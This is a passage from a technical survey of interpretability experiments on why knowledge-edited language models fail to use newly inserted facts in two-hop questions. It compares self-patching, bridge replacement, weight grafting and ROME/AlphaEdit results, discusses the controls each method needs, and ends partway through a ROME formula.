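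After training, the models correctly answered 97% to 100% of the questions they were trained on, which doesn't show that they could state the facts in other words. On the two-hop questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.124 without a patch and 0.504 with the best pair of layers for each question. The last two columns show such gains as the share of initially failed questions that the model answered correctly with at least one pair of layers.

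| Model | Pairs of layers | Unpatched, biomedical | Best pair, biomedical | Failed questions rescued, biomedical | Failed questions rescued, academic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 784 | 0.078 | 0.440 | 39% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1,296 | 0.114 | 0.542 | 48% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 0.124 | 0.504 | 43% | 26% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 256 | 0.102 | 0.316 | 24% | 11% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 784 | 0.126 | 0.404 | 32% | 19% |
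| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 0.182 | 0.458 | 34% | 16% |

These rates are no higher than the 32% to 66% that Biran and colleagues found for facts from pre-training. The comparison is loose because the questions and models differ, but it gives no sign that misplacement is specific to inserted facts. Running the same scan on an unedited model's failures with its own facts would settle whether it is, as the own-knowledge baseline does for accuracy.

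The most effective pairs in the biomedical data form two clusters. One moves states from late layers into middle ones, as in back-patching, and the other moves states from early layers into middle ones, skipping several layers. Late target layers never help, presumably because by then information no longer passes from the subject's name to the later tokens. Dai and colleagues conclude that the model stores the new facts in early and late layers, but that the reasoning that uses them happens in the middle layers.

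### How the map changes during training

Dai and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the supporting facts of one question at a time and repeated the scan during training. With LoRA, the smaller models learned to answer only 30% to 33% of these two-hop questions within 30 passes. They learned to answer those questions about five or six passes after memorising the facts.

Before the model memorised the facts, hardly any patch helped. Once it had, patching between some pair of layers often gave the full answer well before the unpatched model could. Among the runs that eventually succeeded, such a patch worked at the moment of memorisation in 73% of 26 runs with Llama-3.1-8B and 63% of 43 runs with Qwen2.5-7B, while the unpatched models answered correctly in only 12% and 5%. With more training, the successful cells spread towards the diagonal. In runs where they reached it, the model could answer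 unaided, but in the others they stopped short. Dai and colleagues suggest that they stopped because the training loss had almost vanished by then, so nothing drove the fact into further layers.

This is the most direct evidence that a model can contain usable information before using it. Its weakness is that each of these runs taught the model only the few facts behind one question, and so very few answers. If the model wrongly prefers the gene, a patch that merely disturbs this preference could bring up the drug, even if no fact has reached a better layer. The empty maps before memorisation don't rule this out, because the model had not yet learned to produce either name.

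### Controls for position and prompt

Dai and colleagues compared patches at different tokens in about 500 single-question runs where Qwen2.5-7B had memorised the facts but never learned to answer the two-hop question. Patching the subject's name scored 0.64, the marker at the end of the text 0.40, the words for either relation 0.20, a random token 0.14, and the marker at the start 0.05. The effect depends strongly on position, but a score of 0.14 at a random token, on questions the model could not answer, suggests that rescues without a meaningful cause are fairly common.

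In another control on Qwen2.5-3B, Dai and colleagues saved the state at the subject's name in the single-fact training question ("Which gene or protein is expressed in embryo?") and wrote it into the two-hop question. Across all pairs of different layers, the rescue rates were similar to those from ordinary self-patching and correlated with them at 0.80. The useful state therefore doesn't depend on the particular wording of the two-hop question. The correlation is weaker evidence that the state contains the inserted fact, because some of the correlation would arise with any state. For example, a patch into the last few layers fails regardless of what it contains.

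### Choosing the layers after seeing the answer

All the rescue rates above come from choosing the layers with the correct answer in hand. As with the thousands of texts that Patchscopes generates for each question, a single hit is enough. Suppose that each patch has a 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by accident, which is about how often a model would be right if it named one of 1,000 memorised objects at random. If the trials were independent, the chance of at least one success in n trials would be

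P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

This gives 54% for 784 trials and 3% for 28.

Dai and colleagues tested whether any disturbance would recover the correct answer by overwriting the subject's states with those of the subject of another, randomly drawn question. On Qwen2.5-7B, this control reached 0.194, compared with 0.504 for self-patching. But the control took the best of only 28 patches, because each state from the other question went into the layer it came from, whereas self-patching took the best of 784. The gap therefore combines the effect of using the right state with the effect of a search 28 times as large.

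Here too, real trials are correlated because neighbouring layers hold similar states, so an accident rate of 0.1% would produce a false-rescue rate below 54%. How far below is unknown, but Dai and colleagues' figures allow a rough check. The control rescued 8% of the questions that the unpatched model failed (0.070 out of 0.876), and self-patching rescued 43%. If every further round of the control, with a new foreign state, rescued 8% of the questions still unanswered, seven rounds would rescue 44% using 196 patches, a quarter of the number used in self-patching.

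This estimate may understate how much self-patching helps, because some questions are easier to rescue than others and later rounds would probably rescue fewer new ones. But it may also overstate the benefit, because a state from a different subject pulls the model towards that subject's answer, while a state from the right subject, moved to another layer, keeps the model on topic and makes it more likely to produce the right answer by accident.

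Accidental correct answers are even more likely when a question has several correct answers and the scoring accepts any of them. Dai and colleagues score many of their questions this way, since an embryo, for example, expresses many genes. Accidents are also more likely when the model is already close to the answer, because almost any patch is then enough. In a second task, the model had to name the entity that two facts share, such as the carrier protein of two drugs, and it had already learned to output such entities as answers. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.774 on this task without a patch, 0.890 with a state from an unrelated question and 0.956 with self-patching, so the unrelated state produced almost two thirds of the gain from self-patching.

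If rescues often happened by accident, models with more layers should show more of them, because they offer more pairs of layers to try. Models with more layers do show more rescues on the biomedical questions, within both the Qwen and Llama families. On the academic questions, only the model with the fewest layers stands out. In Biran and colleagues' results, Llama 2 13B has more pairs than the 7B version but fewer rescues. Models differ in many ways besides depth, so this is weak evidence either way.

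The same problem arises in research on running a model's layers in a different order. For each input, *Skip a Layer or Loop it?* (2025) searches over sequences that skip or repeat layers of an unchanged model. Štefánik, Kadlčík and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-time Versatility of LLMs*, call picking the best of many such sequences in hindsight "a multiple-comparisons trap". In their tests on a multiple-choice text version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, two thirds of the sequences that a search had marked as valid failed when the answer options were reordered.

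They also chose sequences in advance, using a few solved examples from the same task. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the chosen sequence did better than the normal order in two of seven models and worse in the other five. On ARC-AGI, it raised one 7-billion-parameter model's score from 0.271 to 0.429 on unseen puzzles. Some rearrangements therefore do help, but searching for them in hindsight greatly exaggerates how many.

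A matched control for self-patching would keep everything the same except the state. It would write the states of unrelated subjects into the question through all 784 pairs of layers, score them by the same rule, and repeat this with several subjects. Three other checks cost little:

- Choose the pair of layers on half of the questions and report its accuracy on the other half. With a single pair fixed in advance there is no lottery, and the training method that Dai and colleagues built on their findings does fix one.
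- Require the same pair to rescue a reworded version of the question. This follows the stricter rule of Štefánik and colleagues, who count a sequence only if it succeeds in two independent draws.
- Search the same outputs for a comparable wrong answer. If the 784 patches of the skater's question produce "Estonian" about as often as "Latvian", the rescue means nothing.

Biran and colleagues report no control of this kind for back-patching, so their figures of 32% to 66% are also upper limits. Dai and colleagues describe their own best-pair results as "a diagnostic upper bound". Part of the effect is probably real, given how much it depends on the position, but the published figures don't show how much.

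Hindsight also affects the comparison with step-by-step reasoning. On the biomedical questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.390 with written reasoning and 0.504 with self-patching. But reasoning had only one attempt per question, and Dai and colleagues counted it as wrong whenever the output lacked the label "Answer:". The 0.390 is arguably more useful for diagnosis, because it shows that the model could recall and combine many of these facts without any choice of layers.

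### Where the rescued answer comes from

Even a genuine rescue does not prove that the moved state contained Latvia. The patch adds nothing from outside the model, but the moved state still passes through several layers, and each adds information from its weights. Suppose the state at "Lipnitskaya" after layer 20 represents only the skater. Moving it to layer 6 sends it through layers 7 to 20 again, and the model may look up her new citizenship there for the first time. The original problem would then be a retrieval failure, which the second pass fixed. If the state already represented Latvia, the extra pass would produce the same rescue just by helping the model find the language, and the original problem would be a use failure.

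With the controls in place, self-patching is good evidence against storage failure, but it can't separate the other two failures by itself. A researcher can narrow down the cause by reading the source state before moving it. If Patchscopes and similar methods recover Latvia from that state more often than Estonia, and patching the state rescues the answer, this points to a use failure.

A related objection is that any improvement may come entirely from the extra computation. Moving a state from layer 20 to layer 6 makes the network 14 layers deeper at that token, and a deeper network might answer more questions whatever the reason for the failure. Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024), in *Racing Thoughts*, tested this with facts supplied in the prompt. In one example, the prompt includes an announcement that Egypt's capital has just changed its name from Cairo to Beirut, followed by a question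 about what the capital is called. Gemma 2 9B makes many more mistakes when unrelated sentences surround the announcement. They explain this as a race between two processes, in which the question's tokens read from "Egypt" before the model has finished updating it. Consistent with this, blocking attention to the announcement lowered accuracy only in roughly the first half of the layers.

Back-patching the state at the subject helped in these cases too. Lepori and colleagues then ran a "frozen" version that withholds the extra computation. It gave similar gains, while adding random noise helped only modestly. In this setting, back-patching seems to help because it makes the finished state available early enough. This gives some support to the explanation Biran and colleagues propose, but a fact in the prompt reaches the subject through attention, and a fact in the weights may behave differently.

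Dai and colleagues also patch from early source layers. Moving a state from layer 4 to layer 14 skips ten layers, so additional processing cannot explain why the patch rescues the answer. Relocation may not explain it either, because the patch also deletes whatever layers 5 to 14 had added at the subject's name. For Lipnitskaya that might be Russia, and without it the new fact could take effect at a later token. A researcher could test this by overwriting the middle-layer state with an average taken over many names. If the average rescues as many answers as the early state does, the early state itself contributed nothing.

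### Unnatural states

A middle layer never receives a late layer's state in normal operation, and a network can behave erratically on inputs unlike those it was trained on. The best evidence on how this distorts patching concerns a different kind of unnatural state. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared two ways of removing a fact from a prompt before patching it back in. One adds random noise to the subject's name, and the other replaces the name with a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. On factual questions in GPT-2 XL, noise made the effect of the middle layers look two to five times as large as replacement did.

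The researchers traced part of the problem in a task where GPT-2 small has to complete "John gave a book to" with the other name from earlier in the sentence. Certain attention heads normally give that name 0.58 of their attention. When the researchers swapped names, these heads worked as before, but with the two names' roles exchanged. When they added noise instead, the heads gave 0.26 of their attention to one name and 0.21 to the other, so the noise disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information.

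The work on reordered layers is closer to the case of relocated states. Štefánik and colleagues found that layer sequences that failed tended to push the hidden states away from those the following layers normally receive. The helpful sequences mostly repeated a short block of early or middle layers and kept the states close to normal. If the same holds for self-patching, unnatural states cause more missed rescues than false ones, so a question that no pair of layers rescues may still involve a misplaced fact.

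Some rescues may still be false, because interventions can push states off the network's usual distribution and activate hidden pathways, according to research cited in *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026). *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines this problem. A simple precaution is to move activations between the same two layers on questions the model already answers correctly. If a pair of layers rescues a few failures but ruins most correct answers, moving activations between them has probably damaged the computation instead of repairing it.

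### Backup routes and partial patches

If moving an activation to another layer corrects the answer, that shows the moved activation is sufficient for the right answer, not that the model normally answers such questions that way. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of experiment that are easily confused. Patching an activation from a successful run into a failing one tests whether it is enough to restore the answer, while patching from a failing run into a successful one tests whether the original activation was necessary.

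Restoring a state and damaging it can give conflicting results when a model has more than one route to the answer. If either route A or route B is enough, restoring A rescues a failing run, but damaging A in a successful run changes little, because B acts as a backup. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, later components made up for about 70% of the lost effect. In the skater example, if the model still answered "Latvian" after the state at "citizenship" was damaged, that wouldn't prove the state irrelevant. A successful patch might also work through a backup that plays no part in an ordinary run.

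Judging a patch by exact match misses partial progress, because the result changes only when the patch pushes the right answer above every alternative. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong answers, here "Latvian" and "Russian". This difference can also rise because the patch has damaged the model and lowered the score for "Russian", so both scores need checking separately.

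A more subtle problem affects patches that replace only part of a hidden state. Researchers often train a method to find the single direction in the state that carries a concept, and then change the state only along that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how such a direction can mislead. It can be a mixture of two unrelated ones:

v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant) / √2

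The state differs between the two prompts along v_disconnected, but later layers do not use that direction. The state is the same in both prompts along v_dormant, although a change there would alter the output. Patching along v uses the difference along v_disconnected to move the state along v_dormant. The answer changes as intended, but through v_dormant, which carried no information in either run.

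Makelov and colleagues also showed that patches along one direction correspond roughly to ROME-style edits. A ROME edit could therefore work through a dormant route in a layer that never held the fact, which would explain Hase and colleagues' finding that edits succeed in the "wrong" layers. Other researchers dispute the dormant-route interpretation of such results.

Tanyel and Ayvaz trace a similar excess to the training objective. On a task about film reviews, a direction trained to produce the intended answer moved the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B three times as far as replacing the whole review did. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of separate parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect, and training that rewards a larger effect selects such parts. Changing only the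 objective removed most of the excess.

Back-patching and self-patching replace the whole state and train nothing, so neither problem applies to them directly. But they partly share the cause of those problems, because choosing the best of 784 patches also selects for the largest effect.

### Transplanting the fine-tuned weights

Every patch overwrites what the model had computed at that point, so it is hard to tell whether a component looks the fact up or only passes on what an earlier layer found. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by moving weights instead of activations. It starts from the original model and uses the fine-tuned weights only while the model processes chosen tokens. This overwrites no activations, and the new fact can enter only at those tokens.

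The models were small (1.2 to 2.8 billion parameters) and were fine-tuned on templated sentences about which actors had appeared together in films. They were then tested on completing sentences such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with", and an answer counted as correct if its first token was among the model's top five. Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token recovered nearly the full performance, while using them everywhere except those two places gave results near zero, like the original model. So the model retrieves a fine-tuned fact both by adding it to the subject's representation when processing the name and by recalling it at the last token before the answer.

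In some cases one of the two was enough. The last token alone worked much better in Gemma and Llama than in the older GPT-2 XL and Pythia. There, recall depended mainly on the feedforward (MLP) layers near the end of the network and on the matrix that writes the attention output into the hidden state. The results were similar when the training data contradicted the model's existing knowledge by pairing real films with shuffled casts.

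A two-hop question can't use a fact recalled at the last token, because the new country then appears too late for the second hop. Late recall would explain the answer "Latvia" that Shi observed after plain fine-tuning. This explanation is still a conjecture, because Nief and colleagues tested single facts and name multi-hop questions as a next step.

This would be easy to test on the skater because Shi's edits are LoRAs, which a researcher can switch on and off token by token. If the model answers the direct question with the new country only when the LoRA is on at "is", and switching it on at her name alone has no effect, the model has learned to output that country without associating it with the skater.

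Combining the two methods would also resolve the ambiguity of a rescue. The researcher saves the state from the edited model and writes it into the unedited one, as in the Patchscopes control with an unedited decoder, but now while the unedited model processes the two-hop question. If the unedited model answers "Latvian" more often than it does with states from unrelated edits, the state must have carried Latvia or something equivalent. This works because the unedited model already stores Latvia's language. It would fail on Dai and colleagues' questions because the second fact was also new.

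## Replacing the bridge with the correct entity

Self-patching moves a state that the edited model produced, so the researcher has to work out what that state contained. Bridge replacement avoids this by writing in a state whose content the researcher knows. If the edited model answers "Latvian" once the bridge position represents Latvia, its later layers can do the second hop, and the problem was what that position represented before the replacement. Biran and colleagues mention two earlier methods that also supply the bridge from outside, and they consider it a drawback that someone has to know the entity in advance. This limits the methods' use for repair, but it isn't a problem for diagnosis because whoever inserted the fact knows the entity.

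### The procedure

Shi uses the reference states from the distance measure. For the skater, the test has three steps:

1. Run the unedited model on "This is about Latvia" and save the hidden state at the last token of "Latvia" after layer t.
2. Run the edited model on "The official language of the country where Yulia Lipnitskaya holds citizenship is", and after the same layer t overwrite the state at the end of "citizenship" with the saved one.
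3. Let the remaining layers run and read the answer.

Only one state changes, and the tokens of her name keep theirs, so they can still pass information about Russia to the end of the prompt. The researcher inserts the saved state at the layer it came from, which leaves at most 28 layers to try in Qwen2.5-7B instead of 784 pairs of source and target layers. The researcher can use other questions to choose among them.

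The control patches in Russia or an unrelated country, such as Portugal, instead of the correct entity. If patching in Portugal also produces "Latvian", the patch works by disturbing the model rather than by supplying the entity.

A reverse test puts Russia back at the bridge position in an edited model that answers correctly. If the model then gets the question wrong, its correct answer depended on that position.

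### Where the second hop reads the bridge

The bridge has to be replaced before later tokens have taken information from it. To find out when that happens, Shi took two-hop chains from outside the test set (200 for each Qwen model, 120 for Llama) and wrote the true bridge entity into the unedited models, one layer at a time. The last column repeats the layers from the attention-blocking test, after which later tokens hardly depend on the bridge position.

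| Model | No replacement | Best single layer | Entity named in the question | Layers where replacement works | Reading ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 2–10 | 24 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0–10 | 18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 6–12 | 26 |

All the scores are low because the model doesn't know the second hop in many of these chains. The relevant comparison is with the score when the question names the entity, and the replacement achieves 59% to 91% of that score.

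So the entity has to be in place by about layer 10 or 12, even though later tokens go on reading that position for another 8 to 14 layers. Later replacement probably fails because the last token has by then taken in too much from the original state. The state for Latvia saved at layer 15 should not lack information about the country, since it has already passed through 15 layers as Latvia. The layer limit doesn't seem to depend on using an old entity. When Shi taught Qwen3-4B an invented relation, "holiday destination", replacement in layers 8 to 16 raised second-hop accuracy from 0.10 to 0.80, but replacement from layer 24 onward gave at most 0.17.

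Two other studies found similar results. In Llama 3 8B, Biran and colleagues first detected information passing from the bridge to the last token around layer 10, which is also where replacement stops working in Shi's Llama model. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* reports ROME weight edits to the first hop at different depths of GPT-J. Edits at layer 5 led to 28.3% correct two-hop answers, and edits at layer 20 to 3.3%. Part of the drop is because the layer-20 edits also did much worse on a reworded version of the direct question (31.7% against 92.5%). But the ratio of two-hop to direct accuracy still falls from 31% to 10%, so the depth of the edit seems to matter in its own right. The 10% is based on only eight correct two-hop answers.

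### What fine-tuning leaves at the bridge

Before replacing anything, Shi measured what the edited models had at the bridge position of the test questions. The measurements cover 154 of the 213 questions whose bridge is the new object. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B, the median distance to the new entity was 0.70 before the edit, 0.79 after plain fine-tuning and 0.82 after CaKE. For two vectors of equal length, this distance is

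d = 2(1 − cos θ)

so 0.70 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.65, and 0.79 to about 0.6. On this measure, teaching the model that Lipnitskaya is Latvian moved the bridge slightly away from Latvia.

Yet the share of questions in which the bridge was closer to the new entity than to the old one rose from 23% to 38% (37% after CaKE). Both results can hold if fine-tuning moved many states away from both countries, but more from Russia than from Latvia. It would then have weakened the representation of the old entity without creating one of the new entity. Shi concludes that the second hop still uses the old entity. That may be right for many questions, but the two-way comparison can't show how many, because even a state that resembles neither country has to be closer to one of them.

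AlphaEdit changes early MLP layers at the subject's name and doesn't train on the bridge phrase, yet it leaves the bridge closer to the new entity in 71% of questions. The edited model answers 53% of the 213 questions, almost the same as the unedited model's 54% on its own facts. Across 18 trained variants of Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy correlates at 0.95 with how often the bridge is closer to the new entity. Several of the 18 are settings of the repair that Shi proposes, which trains that distance directly, so the correlation is weaker evidence than the result from AlphaEdit, which was designed for something else.

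### What the replacement changes

Shi then ran the replacement on all 213 questions, at one layer inside the reading window. The scores count only the sentence-completion version of each question, so they are lower than the figures of about 0.30 and 0.54, which count either version.

| Model | Edited, with the new entity at the bridge | Unedited, original facts, no replacement | Unedited, with the new entity at the bridge |
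|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54–0.55 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.35–0.45 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.45–0.51 | 0.45 | 0.58 |

Without replacement, the edited models score 0.21 to 0.28. Replacing the bridge with the old entity or an unrelated one gives at most 0.20, so the gain depends on which entity the researcher supplies. This is a much better control than any in the published self-patching results.

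In the control, the edited models still answer up to 20 questions in 100 correctly with the wrong country at the bridge, so some of the 21 to 28 they originally got right without help probably never depended on the bridge. The 31 questions whose answers occur in the training text are obvious candidates.

Shi ran the reverse test on models trained with the proposed repair. Putting the old entity back lowered the share of questions they answered correctly from 0.51–0.53 to 0.12–0.31, so most of their correct answers depended on the bridge position. The test doesn't show whether this also holds for a plainly fine-tuned model, which answers fewer questions correctly.

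On Qwen2.5, the edited model still scores 13 or 14 points below the unedited model when both get the same replacement, so the replacement does not undo all the damage. The patched edited model scores 0.54, and the unedited model scores 0.51 on its original facts, but the 0.51 was measured without a replacement, and the unedited model also improves when it gets a clean bridge. Shi found the same improvement on 758 questions about authors the model already knew, where replacement at layer 8 raised accuracy from 0.27 to 0.39.

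### A split per 100 questions

The figures for Qwen2.5-7B allow a rough division of the failures. Out of 100 questions, the edited model correctly answers about 25 unaided and 54 after the replacement. The unedited model correctly answers 68 after the same replacement.

| Questions | Edited model | Edited, with replacement | Unedited, with replacement | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Right | Right | Right | No failure, or a correct answer that bypasses the bridge |
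| 29 | Wrong | Right | Right | The bridge lacks the new entity in a usable form |
| 14 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Fine-tuning has damaged or overridden the later steps |
| 32 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The model doesn't know the second hop, or the patch falls short |

The 29 rescued questions can include both retrieval failures and use failures, because a clean state for Latvia helps whether the model had Russia at the bridge, nothing clear, or a representation of Latvia that was too weak or came too late. Most of the 29 are probably retrieval failures, since the distances suggest that the new entity is present in only a minority of cases.

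The edited model gets the next 14 questions wrong even with the correct entity in place, although the unedited model can answer them. The edit may have trained the model to write "Latvia" after phrases like "holds citizenship is", whatever the bridge contains, or it may have damaged what the model knows about Latvia. The wrong answers should help distinguish these causes, since the first would produce "Latvia" and the second would produce the wrong language.

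Missing knowledge accounts for perhaps 9 to 14 of the last 32, since the unedited models answer 86% to 91% of the second hops correctly. In most of the others, the patch may be imperfect. A state taken from "This is about Latvia" is not exactly what the model would form at the word "citizenship", and her name still carries associations with Russia. So 68 is the ceiling for this patch, and the model might do much better with a perfect bridge.

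The table assumes that the successes are nested, meaning that the replacement never spoils an answer that was right before, and that the unedited model can answer everything the edited one can. The totals cannot confirm this. In general,

questions rescued = 29 + questions spoiled

If the patch makes 5 of the 25 originally correct answers wrong, it must have corrected 34 others. The number corrected could in principle be anywhere from 29 to 54, and only a question-by-question comparison can determine it.

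Sampling error also matters for the smaller group. If we treat the scores as independent, the 95% interval is about 20 to 38 for the 29 and about 5 to 23 for the 14. The proportions also differ between models. On Llama-3-8B, between 12 and 22 questions in 100 belong to the third row, so interference from the edit may matter about as much for that model as the missing bridge.

### What the patch cannot show

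The replacement gives the model the answer to the first hop, so a correct final answer is evidence that the second hop works, but not that the model stored the inserted fact. Nobody had taught the unedited model that Lipnitskaya is Latvian, and it still answered 68% of such questions correctly once the bridge position represented the new entity. Evidence for storage still has to come from the direct questions.

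The same limit applies to the simpler version of the test, which names the bridge entity in the prompt. *Atoms, Not Knowledge* (2026) studies facts written into a memory module attached to a language model. The model answered 13 of 50 two-hop questions unaided, and 27 of 50 when the prompt supplied the intermediate entity. It had access to the module throughout, so a closed gate doesn't explain the difference. *Atoms, Not Knowledge* concludes that the facts are available but that the model doesn't retrieve them as an intermediate step. However, the improvement alone shows only that the model could do many of the second hops. The scores (26% and 54%) almost match Shi's, presumably by coincidence, given the different method and the small sample.

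A failed replacement would point to a use failure if the model names the official language of Latvia when asked directly, but not when Latvia is present only as a hidden state. The small transformer that Zhang and colleagues trained should behave this way on the questions it never learned to answer.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest a better source for the patch. They replaced the bridge state with a state for the same entity from a different fact, so both states came from descriptions rather than the entity's name. As training went on, the model more often kept its answer to two-hop training questions after this swap, and the rise coincided with its success on new questions. Random noise in the same place lowered performance. They also changed the second relation so the model could not rely on an answer it had already computed. For the skater, the equivalent would be the state at "citizenship"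 in a question about someone the unedited model identifies as Latvian. That state would fit the sentence better than one from "This is about Latvia".

### Whether the patch uses the normal route

Like self-patching, bridge replacement can create an unnatural state, which may activate a hidden pathway. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* found unnatural states across many types of intervention, but they don't always make the answer misleading, since the unusual part may not affect the later layers.

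*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) introduces a test for the harmful case. The test reruns the patched model while keeping each later MLP neuron within the range it shows in normal runs that give the same answer, and measures how much of the preference for that answer disappears. In four unmodified models, including Qwen2.5-7B, no successful patch of a whole hidden state lost more than the usual margin between the two answers.

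This is mildly reassuring for bridge replacement, which also overwrites a whole state. But the tasks were choosing a verb form, a pronoun or a name, and the patches came from closely matched prompts. The check can also miss hidden routes. When Liu and Chen planted artificial ones in the models, it caught 80% to 94% of the answers that came through them if single neurons left their normal range, but at most 2.6% if only the combination of neurons was abnormal. The best evidence that bridge replacement uses a meaningful route is still that inserting Latvia works and inserting other countries doesn't.

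### Missing from the bridge, or stored in the wrong place

Shi argues that the inserted fact goes unused because the entity that the second hop needs never forms at the bridge. Dai and colleagues instead argue that usable knowledge is present but doesn't reach the middle layers. The two sets of experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | Shi | Dai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| New facts in the question | First hop only | Both hops |
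| Facts inserted at once | One | 1,000 |
| Source of the state | The unedited model reading the correct entity | The edited model processing the same question |
| Position of the patch | End of the phrase describing the bridge | Subject's name |
| Choice of layers | One layer within a window found on other chains | The best pair for each question |
| What a success supports | The second hop works | The model contains something usable |

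The difference in position is smaller than it looks. In "Which drug targets the genes or proteins that are expressed in embryo?", the phrase describing the bridge ends with the subject's name, whereas in the skater's question the subject's name and the end of that phrase are separate.

Most of the findings are compatible. The citizenship could be recoverable from late layers at "Lipnitskaya" while the middle layers at "citizenship" contain nothing that resembles Latvia. In that case, moving a late state to an earlier layer would help, and so would inserting a representation of Latvia from outside. Both diagnoses predict that the new entity is missing where the second hop reads it. They differ on whether the edited model forms a usable representation of Latvia anywhere while it processes the question.

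Neither study answers that question. Shi measured only the bridge position and supplied the entity from outside, so would have missed a usable copy elsewhere. Dai and colleagues used the model's own states, but they found each rescue by making hundreds of attempts, and the moved state may have led the model to look up the fact afresh. Their questions also depend on a second new fact, which fine-tuning may have stored as badly as the first.

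One result favours Shi's account, at least for questions like the one about the skater. Dai and colleagues developed a method that trains the middle layers' representations at the subject's name to be more like those in the late layers. This should help if the late layers hold a usable representation of Latvia. The method nearly doubled the Qwen models' accuracy on Dai's own questions, but in Shi's test it scored below plain fine-tuning on all three models. It also badly damaged the models' recall of unrelated facts in that test, which may partly explain the low scores.

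A third possibility is that the entity is in the right place but in the wrong form. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoLoop*, trained a small transformer from scratch that runs the same layers twice, so that the second pass can use every fact the first pass can. After the first pass, the correct bridge entity was readable with a probability of essentially 1. The model still answered only 8.3% of two-hop questions about facts that it had never had to combine in training. Between the two passes, they mixed the bridge state with the clean input vector for whichever entity the model itself ranked highest:

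new state = (1 − α) · old state + α · vector of the decoded entity

With α = 0.1, accuracy rose to 25.9%, and with α around 0.5 it approached 100%. Unlike in bridge replacement, the model was not given the correct entity, so this is a clear case of use failure, though in an artificial model with an unusual design.

Liu and colleagues propose that models recall broadly in early layers and select later, and that multi-hop questions fail because the recall or the selection is too weak. On this reading of the patching results, a replacement would strengthen a candidate that was already present. The formula above could test this, with the reference state for Latvia in place of the decoded entity. If the edited model already has a weak representation of Latvia, it should switch to "Latvian" at a smaller α than the unedited model does. If both switch at the same α, the edit left no representation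 of Latvia at the bridge for the patch to strengthen.

### The experiment that would decide

The deciding experiment is the follow-up to self-patching that patches the edited model's own states into the unedited model. Bridge replacement supplies a position and a layer known to work for questions like the one about the skater.

1. Run the two-hop question on the edited model and save the states at "Lipnitskaya" and at "citizenship" after every layer.
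2. Switch off the LoRA and run the same question on the unedited model, writing one saved state into the bridge position at a layer inside the window, such as layer 8 in Qwen2.5-7B.
3. Choose the best source layer on half of the questions and report the accuracy on the other half.

Existing results provide a basis for comparison. A clean state for the new entity gives 68 correct answers in 100, and states from unrelated edits would show how many correct answers come from guessing.

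If states from some late layer at her name came close to 68, the edited model would have had a usable representation of Latvia in the wrong place, as Dai and colleagues argue. If no layer at either position did better than the unrelated edits, Shi's account would fit better. A result in between seems quite likely, and would mean that different questions fail for different reasons.

A negative result needs one more check, because a late state might contain Latvia in a form that layer 8 can't use. The researcher can run the same transfer with people whom the unedited model already correctly identifies as Latvian. If their late states don't transfer either, the failure isn't evidence about the edit. The method of Fu and colleagues could then help by writing in the clean version of the country whose reference state is closest to the saved state. This would probably not achieve much at the bridge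 position, because even when the only choices were the old and new entities, the state was closer to the new one in only 38% of questions.

Finally, the researcher could run ordinary bridge replacement on Dai and colleagues' questions, writing the gene IGFBP3 into the bridge position of the edited model. If the model still failed to name mecasermin, the drug that targets this gene, much of the apparent routing problem would come from the second new fact.

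## When the inserted fact is the second hop

The skater's question names the person whose fact has changed. In the Stephen King example, the edit makes King a citizen of Latvia, and the model completes "The author of *Misery* is a citizen of". The inserted fact is now the second hop, so the edit has to take effect for King, the bridge entity, even though the prompt never names him.

When the inserted fact is the second hop, finding King in the hidden states at "Misery" is no longer evidence about the edit, because the unedited model should represent him there too. Latvia is now the final answer, so once the model has retrieved it, it has little left to do except output it. The diagnosis therefore depends on whether the two-hop question activates the edit. If the model answers "Latvia" when asked about King by name, but the two-hop question does not activate the edit, this is a clear case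 of retrieval failure.

### The same edit at either end of the chain

Like ROME, AlphaEdit changes early MLP layers in response to the subject's name, and it adds a constraint that protects the layers' output on ordinary text. Shi split its results by which hop the edit changed, and scores were much lower for the second hop. When only the first hop was edited, Qwen2.5-7B answered 58% of the two-hop questions, Llama-3-8B 30% and Qwen3-8B 39%. When only the second hop was edited, they answered 9%, 6% and 12%.

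The first-hop figures come from small samples, with only 23 questions for Llama. On Shi's larger set of 213 first-hop questions, the three models score between 0.46 and 0.53, so the true contrast is probably even larger. The models do no better on questions with both hops edited than on those with only the second edited (0.02 to 0.10).

AlphaEdit also keeps 92% to 99% of the model's other facts intact in Shi's tests. Its precision and its failure on second hops probably have the same cause. If an edit takes effect only when King's name appears, it won't change other people's citizenship, but it also won't work when the question describes King without naming him.

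### Why the edit stays inactive

The ROME formula shows why. For an activation k′, the edited layer's output shifts by v − Wk times the factor

g(k′) = (C⁻¹k)ᵀk′ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

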